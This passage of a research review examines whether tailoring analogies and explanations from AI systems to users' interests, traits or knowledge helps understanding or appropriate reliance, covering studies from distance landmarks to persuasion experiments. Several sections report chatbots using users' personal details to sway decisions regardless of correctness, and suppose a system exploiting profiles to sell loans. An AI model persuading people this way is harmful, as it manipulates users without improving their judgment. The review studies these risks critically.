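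Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only opinions and didn't test whether anyone understood the distances better. The version without an analogy also had no map, and people rated the whole article, including its graphics, so the map alone may have raised the ratings. The missing map doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of landmark. But the statistical tests seem to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, so the differences are less certain than they look.

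This is about the easiest kind of analogy to personalise. A distance has only one dimension, so the landmark needs to match it in only one respect. The multiplier makes the match almost exact, and a computer can check it by division. The reader's address is also a reasonable guide to which places they know.

The accuracy of an AI system is a single number too, yet in the loan study, familiarity with the source made no difference to people's reliance. To use an analogy, people have to know the particular property it relies on, which may explain this result. Someone who walks to a park experiences the distance itself, but few people count how often the weather forecast is right. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when choosing landmarks for areas. They left out department stores, because shoppers can know a store well without knowing its floor area, and used places such as parks and stadiums.

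An easy multiplier may also matter more than a personal connection. Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, studied how to choose comparisons for unfamiliar numbers. A Decision Science News article about their research compares describing the same number of people as the population of California or as ten times that of Oklahoma. California is the better choice even for someone from Oklahoma, partly because people find it hard to multiply by ten in this way.

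### Explaining a physics curve with bees

Most things that need an analogy have more than one dimension. For example, the Morse potential curve in physics shows how the potential energy of two atoms depends on the distance between them. When the atoms are very close, they repel each other and the energy is high. As the distance grows, the energy falls to a minimum at the equilibrium distance, where attraction and repulsion balance. Beyond this point the atoms attract each other, so pulling them apart takes energy and the curve rises again, then levels off as the attraction fades.

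*Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) analysed explanations of this curve by 839 students, most of them future engineers. For extra credit, the students explained it in their own words, then as they would to a second grader, and then using an everyday subject of their choice, such as basketball or baking. Afterwards they asked an AI to do the same three tasks.

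Only 323 students (38%) used an analogy in their explanation for the second grader, compared with 96% of the AI's explanations. When the students had to use a subject of their choice, 805 (96%) produced an analogy. Sirnoorkar and colleagues recorded whether each explanation contained an analogy, but not whether the analogy was correct, and they didn't analyse the AI's analogies about the students' chosen subjects. Almost every student could produce a personal analogy when asked, but the results don't show that these analogies were good or that students learned from them.

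About 52% of students found it easy to explain the curve through their own subject, while around 30% found it easy to explain it to a second grader. This may be partly because they had already explained the curve twice. Those who found it easy most often credited the freedom to choose the subject, use their own vocabulary and focus on some parts of the curve while overlooking others. This freedom makes an analogy easier to write but can hide where it doesn't fit. Students who found the task hard mostly had trouble matching the curve to their subject. Others couldn't think of a suitable comparison, didn't understand the curve well enough or thought they were bad at analogies.

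One student, a beekeeper, compared the atoms to a bee and a flower. The table shows how well this analogy and another student's, which compared the atoms to two friends, fit the curve.

| Feature of the curve | Bee and flower | Two friends |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms attract each other when they are some distance apart | The bee is drawn to the flower | Friends who haven't met for a while want to see each other |
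| They repel each other when they are too close | Missing, because the bee lands and can't get any closer | Friends who are always together get annoyed |
| Their potential energy is lowest at the equilibrium distance | The bee needs the least effort | The friends are happiest |
| It takes energy to separate them | Wrong, because the bee leaves by itself after pollinating the flower | Missing |
| The attraction fades at great distances | Missing | Friends who haven't met for years drift apart |

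The bee analogy leaves out repulsion, so it can't explain why the curve rises steeply on the left or why the atoms settle at a distance from each other. The part about pollination is misleading because atoms don't leave the lowest point unless something supplies the energy.

The comparison with friends fits better, although the student who wrote it misread the graph and put the equilibrium where the curve crosses the axis. This student was writing for a second grader and chose a relationship that almost everyone knows rather than a personal hobby. A third student, whose subject was reading, matched the climax of a story to a peak in potential energy, but the curve has its lowest point there.

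These published examples are too few to show that personal subjects generally fit worse, but they illustrate why counting analogies isn't enough, since the results count all three comparisons equally.

### Enjoying a lesson and learning from it

Educational researchers have more evidence on whether people learn better when material matches their interests. They call this matching context personalisation, and most of their experiments use rewritten mathematics problems. Bernacki and Walkington (2018), in *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning*, describe two ways it could work. The new context may remind students of something they know or make them more interested in the task. They also note that few studies had found benefits for both interest and achievement.

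EdSurge (2013) describes an experiment by Candace Walkington with 145 high-school algebra students who used tutoring software. Half received problems with stories that matched their interests in areas such as sports, music or food, and the others received the standard problems, which had the same mathematics. The results gave initial evidence that matching problems to interests can improve learning.

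Walkington told Education Week (2012) that a maths problem's story doesn't matter much to students who are fluent in mathematics and interested in it, because they see a linear equation whatever the story is. Struggling students, Walkington said, often wouldn't attempt a problem. This resembles Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's finding that analogies help only people who still have room to improve.

A problem about basketball isn't an analogy, however. Someone writing the problem can make it fit a linear equation by inventing a player who scores the same number of points in every game, whereas an analogy has to use the relations that basketball already has. These experiments can therefore show that a favourite subject motivates people or reminds them of useful knowledge, but not that it would make a good source for an analogy.

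Trials with language models have had mixed results. *PAIGE* (Do, Shafqat and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of studying a textbook chapter for about 11 minutes. Some of the 180 American college students read the chapter, some heard an AI-generated podcast about it, and others heard a version of the podcast adapted to their age group, major, interests and preferred learning style. They then answered ten questions. The ratings below are out of 7 and averaged over the three subjects.

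| Material | Philosophy score | Psychology score | Government score | Attractiveness | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 5.95 | 4.80 | 7.15 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Generic podcast | 5.85 | 4.75 | 6.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Personalised podcast | 7.30 | 5.70 | 6.70 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Students with the personalised podcast answered about one more question correctly than those with the generic one, but they found it no more attractive and only slightly more stimulating. Greater enjoyment therefore probably doesn't explain their higher scores. Students liked the generic podcast better than the textbook but didn't learn more from it. Students studying government scored highest with the textbook.

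This is a fairer test of personalisation than most, because the same system made both podcasts. But the system adapted them to several characteristics at once, so the study can't show whether interests were the characteristic that mattered.

A published excerpt also shows how personalisation can damage an explanation. The psychology chapter covers primary reinforcers, which are rewards that people don't have to learn to enjoy. The generic podcast gave food, water and sleep as examples. For a student who liked K-pop, the personalised version used seeing a favourite band live. Fans have to get to know a band before they can love it, so this is a worse example than food. The system was supposed to check every transcript against the textbook, but this example got through.

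In *Learning in Context* (2025), Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues gave 20 students lessons that a language model had adapted to their majors and interests, and gave another 20 the original, human-written lessons. The first group scored higher on a test, found the lessons more engaging and had more confidence in the lessons' accuracy. But the two versions also differed in who wrote them, and experts had found the originals dry. To isolate the effect of personalisation, the researchers would have needed a generic version by the same model.

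One student in this study said that a comparison between a neural network and a video game's quest log "just clicked instantly". A quest log is a list of tasks for the player, and it isn't obvious which part of it would correspond to the network's connections, which change during training. The student may have learned something from the comparison, but feeling that it clicked isn't evidence of that.

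In *EDUMATH* (2025), 12 pupils received mathematics problems about topics they had chosen. All but one preferred these to the standard problems, but they performed about equally well on both. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) reviews similar research. In one study it covers, personalised problems improved elementary pupils' motivation, interest and performance. In another, teachers used ChatGPT to personalise problems for seventh-graders, who rated the problems fairly low for interest and for how closely they matched the pupils' own interests.

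The name of a person's hobby may be too little information for writing an analogy that suits them. *One-Topic-Doesn't-Fit-All* (2025) adapted English reading tests to learners' interests. The average score of the group with personalised texts rose from 73 to 87 out of 100, but some of these learners found that the text wasn't what they had expected from the topic. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (Ikram, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 600 problems around 20 common interests. The most frequent faults were unrealistic situations and a poor match with students' actual experience. People who know the hobby well are the most likely to notice such faults.

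### Familiar sources that don't fit

*Flawed but Memorable* (Bernstein and Sibia, 2026) studied analogies that had to draw on a person's interests. Ten computing students thought aloud while reading explanations of two programming concepts. Each student read two plain technical explanations and two analogies based on their own hobbies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the candidate texts for both kinds of explanation. Most students found the analogies more engaging or memorable, but they also found many faults in them.

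One of the concepts was recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it until one is simple enough to solve directly. The analogy for a student who liked badminton was a rally. The student objected that a rally can last any number of shots and doesn't get closer to an end with each one, so it resembles a loop. They suggested golf instead, because each stroke covers less distance than the one before. The student probably knew badminton better than most people do, but that knowledge couldn't make a rally a closer match for recursion.

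The main problem with choosing the source a person knows best is that it may not share the necessary relations with the target. Almost any nearby park can help to explain the size of an area, because the multiplier makes up for the difference. But recursion needs a source with a repeated step, a problem that shrinks and a stopping point, and the Morse curve needs one with attraction, repulsion and a balance between them. The more relations the source has to share with the target, the fewer hobbies will fit, and a given person may have none of them.

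People who know an analogy's source in detail can also draw inferences that the writer did not intend. The other concept was the linked list, a chain of items in which each item records only where to find the next. One student's analogy used *One Piece*, a Japanese comic series whose characters sail from island to island with a compass that points only to the next one. In the analogy, the compass at the last island points to nothing, which marks the end of the list. But the student knew that ships in the series can sail past the last island and return to the first, which makes the route a circular list, a different structure.

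Someone who had never read *One Piece* would have believed the analogy and correctly concluded that the list ends, but a fan who was new to programming might have concluded that the list loops. The student in the study avoided this mistake because they already understood linked lists. They still liked the analogy and said they might think of linked lists that way in future.

Bernstein and Sibia see an advantage in this, because people who know a source well can spot where an analogy goes wrong. They suggest that teachers set flawed analogies as exercises for students to correct. But they note that this requires knowledge of the target. All ten students had that knowledge from a course on both concepts, while most patients reading about a biopsy don't have it.

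An analogy may be of little use to people who already understand what it explains. Bernstein and Sibia describe an experiment by Cao, Porter and Zingaro (2016), who taught some introductory computing topics with analogies and others without. The analogies significantly improved short-term performance only for recursion. Students from other subjects benefited more from the recursion analogy than computing majors, who sometimes did worse with it.

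Personalisation didn't have a consistent effect on trust either. One student said they were less critical of an analogy because someone had tailored it to them, while another trusted the analogies less for the same reason. A student who enjoyed Minecraft preferred the technical explanation to the Minecraft analogy because the technical explanation was complete in itself. However, the study can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of using analogies, since none of the generic explanations was an analogy. Comparing golf and badminton analogies for the same badminton player would be more informative.

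Bernstein and Sibia recommend that designers ask people what they know well, not just what interests them, and check that an analogy fits before anyone sees it. A designer could do this by first rejecting every source that lacks the necessary relations, then choosing the one the user knows best from the rest. For distances, Kim and colleagues' formula can weigh both fit and familiarity because the multiplier is a number. No comparable formula exists for an analogy between badminton and recursion, and the language model that evaluated analogies for Barakat and Kochmar was least reliable at judging whether the parts correspond.

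One of the computing students proposed that the AI offer two or three analogies and let the user choose. That would help people avoid analogies based on subjects they don't know, but a beginner couldn't tell which of the remaining analogies was wrong.

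## Fitting explanations of AI advice to the user

The trials with landmarks and hobbies mostly measured whether people liked an explanation or learned from it, but someone who receives AI advice also has to decide whether to follow it. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether explanations of AI outputs should differ from user to user.

### Explaining hints to students

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, studied a program that teaches students an algorithm for finding values for several variables that satisfy a set of rules. The program gives a hint when a student behaves like earlier students who learned little, for example by repeatedly resetting the problem. In a new version, students could click a button to ask why they had received the hint, and then read up to six pages about how the program had classified them.

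Conati and colleagues compared 24 students who opened the explanations with 17 who received only hints. Another 25 of the 72 participants never received a hint. On average, the explanations made no significant difference to learning. Between the first test and the last, students who opened the explanations gained 49% of the marks they had initially missed, and those who received only hints gained 45% (p = 0.7). However, students who opened the explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful.

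The researchers then tested 11 characteristics one at a time, including personality traits, working memory and reading proficiency. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn more without them (p = 0.035). With explanations, good readers found the hints less confusing and weaker readers found them more confusing. Conati and colleagues concluded that explanations should be personalised.

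The evidence for this is fragile. If none of the 11 characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach p < 0.05 about 43% of the time. The result for reading was stronger (p = 0.0016), but it came from testing 99 combinations of characteristics and survey questions. The comparison also left out six students who never opened the explanations, but the other group probably included some students who wouldn't have opened them either.

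A follow-up, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), changed the explanations for the students who seemed to need them. It recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, the inclination to enjoy effortful thinking. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened with each hint, and a message asked them to reconsider if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. The other 16 had to click to see the explanation, as before.

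The first group looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the second group, and also learned more. However, the study had no students with high scores on the two traits. If the automatic page would have helped those students too, the program should show it to everyone without requiring a personality test.

### Checking comments with an AI

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked whether personalisation was a "rabbit hole". Their 149 participants spent 20 minutes acting as moderators for a social media company, checking comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The explanation highlighted the ten words that counted most towards each label and showed their weights. Participants then took a 15-point test of how the system worked and rated their own understanding and trust.

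Nimmo and colleagues examined whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted the test score. Only age and openness to new ideas did, and both went with lower scores. The effect of age was small, with scores falling by about one point for every 20 years. Age and the personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers also doubt the result for openness, because their ten-item personality questionnaire measures that trait poorly. They suggest that lay users may be more alike than different.

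Participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.01), but people who felt they understood the system tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.20). A program that kept adjusting its explanations until each user reported understanding them could therefore raise trust without improving understanding.

### Traits and knowledge

Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Nimmo and colleagues showed explanations to everyone in their study, so they could tell who scored well but not whose scores improved because of an explanation. The invented scores below show why this matters.

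| Students | Score without explanation | Score with explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less conscientious | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| More conscientious | 60 | 50 | −10 |

Researchers who saw only the scores of people given explanations would conclude that conscientiousness made no difference, even though the explanation helped one group and harmed the other. Conversely, if older people score a point lower than younger people with or without an explanation, age predicts understanding but is no reason to write them a different explanation.

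The explanations differed too. Reading proficiency is more likely to matter for six pages about a classification method than for ten highlighted words.

Neither study tested whether the effect of an explanation depended on what people already knew about the subject. Nimmo and colleagues deliberately chose a task that requires no special knowledge, and all the students in Conati and colleagues' study had just read the same textbook chapter. Yet the research on medical risks suggests that people benefit when they have something left to learn and can follow the explanation. Conati and colleagues cite a similar finding that explaining an assistant's suggestions in a game helped only players who had rated themselves as poor at the game.

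Conscientiousness is a weak substitute for this kind of information, because we can't reliably infer from it how much a person knows about a subject such as skin lesions.

### Analogies from the user's own job

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested analogies drawn from each user's work, studies or hobbies. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that plans to build a flood barrier. Experts recommend setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

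The assistant gave everyone the same arguments. For half of the participants, it said it would explain these arguments "based on your background in" their field, and then used analogies and terms from that field. The researchers also varied its tone, so half of each group received greetings, praise and emojis.

The personal analogies made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget later rejected it. When the assistant's tone was neutral, the analogies made it less persuasive, since people's confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less than without them. The analogies did not have this effect when the tone was warm, and they didn't significantly change trust with either tone.

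Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments by adding material unrelated to the budget. The personalised answers were about 21 words longer and easier to read, and once the researchers allowed for these differences, the loss of persuasiveness was no longer significant. The experiment compared personal analogies with answers that weren't personalised, so it can't show how a generic analogy would have performed.

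### Arguments from the user's own life

A different kind of personalisation did change decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers had chosen them so that any order was defensible. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned by rotation regardless of the participant's first ranking.

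All participants received the same financial evidence, but for half of them the chatbot connected its arguments to their age, occupation, income, household and values. It might tell someone that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Of the people who received these personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't, and they moved closer to the chatbot's ranking. Matching the chatbot's style to the user's personality had no reliable effect.

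People noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by the chatbot, but they didn't rate it as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. The personal arguments had a narrower effect than the rankings suggest. People's stated likelihood of investing in the chatbot's favourite company rose by 17.5 points out of 100 with them and by 16.0 without, not a significant difference.

One likely reason the two experiments differ is that a person's age and income affect which investment suits them, whereas a hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. An experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), cited by Yazan and colleagues, is consistent with this. In it, people agreed with AI advice more often in two of three tasks when the explanation matched their own criteria for the decision. But the investors may also have been more responsive because they were judging something closer to their own interests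 than an imaginary city's finances.

### Persuasion when the advice is wrong

Neither experiment had a correct answer, so neither can show whether personalisation improves RAIR or RSR. In the stock experiment, personal arguments drew people towards the chatbot's rankings even though the rankings came from a rota, not an analysis of the companies. This illustrates the main danger of personalisation, because a program can link an argument to someone's job whether the argument is good or bad.

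Suppose a personalised explanation makes people switch to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements instead of 50%, whether or not the AI is right. The table shows the result for 100 disagreements over yes/no questions, with a good AI and a poor one.

| Measure | Good AI (right in 70): before | After | Poor AI (right in 40): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
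| RSR | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Correct decisions | 50 | 58 | 50 | 46 |

In both cases, people are no better at telling good advice from bad. But with the good AI they make eight more correct decisions, so a study that reported only accuracy would count the personalised explanation as a success. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly points out that researchers need an AI that is wrong often enough to expose misplaced trust, because people who believe everything do well when the AI is almost always right.

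Several recent experiments have measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately, using explanations that were not personalised. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* didn't help people reject wrong advice either. These explanations already persuaded people without making them better at telling right advice from wrong, and personalising them could strengthen that effect.

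*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) suggests how this could happen. Among people with no experience of AI, text explanations were the most convincing format whether the AI was right or wrong. When these people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 73.3% of the time after reading a text explanation. Bar charts misled people with experience of AI most often (59.0%). A designer who chose text for novices because it was the most convincing format would therefore have misled them more often than with any other format. The percentages come from narrow subsets of the data and may be imprecise.

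More persuasive wording doesn't always increase reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Reliance seemed to fall again with extremely persuasive explanations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the versions. Some users may therefore resist overly persuasive explanations, as they may have done when the neutral assistant said it would use their background.

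### Finding out what a user knows

To fit an explanation to someone's knowledge, a system first has to estimate that knowledge. The simplest method is to ask. Yazan and colleagues needed only a few questions about work, studies and hobbies, and users can decide how much to reveal. But people's answers don't perfectly reflect what they understand. Specific questions may help. In the questionnaire that Yazan and colleagues adapted to measure AI literacy, people rate how familiar they are with particular terms. In the original version, which covered the web, these ratings predicted people's skills better than a general rating of their own ability.

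A short test provides better evidence but takes more effort. Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of getting one four-option question right, but less than a 2% chance of getting three right in a row. The questions would also have to cover the relation that the analogy uses, such as how often a five-day forecast is right, and not just the weather in general. Testing several possible sources for the analogy this way could take longer than reading the explanation. Nimmo and colleagues think even a questionnaire about the user is worthwhile only for a system that people use repeatedly. Few people would want to take a quiz before they read a biopsy result, and their answers would leave a record of what they don't know.

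A system can also infer knowledge from behaviour, with no effort from the user, as the tutoring program did from students' clicks. In an earlier evaluation, it classified 84% of users correctly as high or low learners. That program had data from 110 people doing the same task. Past conversations with a chatbot are harder to interpret, since someone who often asks about baking may be a professional, a beginner or a parent helping with homework.

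Inference also intrudes the most on users' privacy. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already store information about their users, and Rahman and colleagues note that ChatGPT introduced a feature in June 2026 that lets people connect their financial accounts. The profile in the stock experiment included ethnicity, location and household income. A system could use details like these to explain a loan decision in terms the user cares about, but it could just as easily use them to sell the user a loan.

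One of the computing students proposed offering users a choice of analogies. This requires no user profile, because the system does not need to store the choice. However, users have more to read each time, and they may pick the analogy they like best rather than the one that helps them understand.

### Withholding explanations and prompting checks

A personalised system could leave out an explanation that someone doesn't need, or suggest that they check the advice before accepting it, instead of trying to make the explanation more convincing. Conati and colleagues propose withdrawing explanations from highly conscientious students, who seemed to learn better without them, but this proposal rests on the same fragile result as their case for personalisation.

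*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) applies a similar idea to the advice itself. It simulates an AI advisor fitted to an individual decision-maker and scores it by the improvement in decisions minus a penalty for giving advice. Interrupting someone who would have been right anyway therefore doesn't raise the score. The decision-makers are also simulated, using assumptions about how confidence affects their use of advice, so the approach needs testing on real people.

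The evidence for prompts is mixed. Bahel and colleagues' message was part of a design that made students spend longer on explanations, but it urged students to read the program's reasons rather than question them. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on incorrect answers when the language model provided sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. Those cues gave people a way to notice mistakes and required no information about the user.

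Knowing how often a user is right could help a system decide when a check is worthwhile. Suppose someone is right in 75% of similar cases and disagrees with the AI over a yes/no question. By the formula used for the loan study, if the AI has a 90% chance of being right in this case, it is right in 75% of such disagreements. If its chance is only 60%, it is right in 33% of them, and the user should usually keep their own answer. The system could explain its advice when its chance is 90% and encourage the user to look again when it is 60%.

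This calculation requires estimates of the AI's chance of being right and the user's. The first has to be accurate for the case at hand, and if the AI's chance is low, the system should tell every user. The second requires a record of the user's past decisions with known outcomes. A hospital could collect one for a radiologist who reads scans every day, but a patient with a first biopsy report has no such record.
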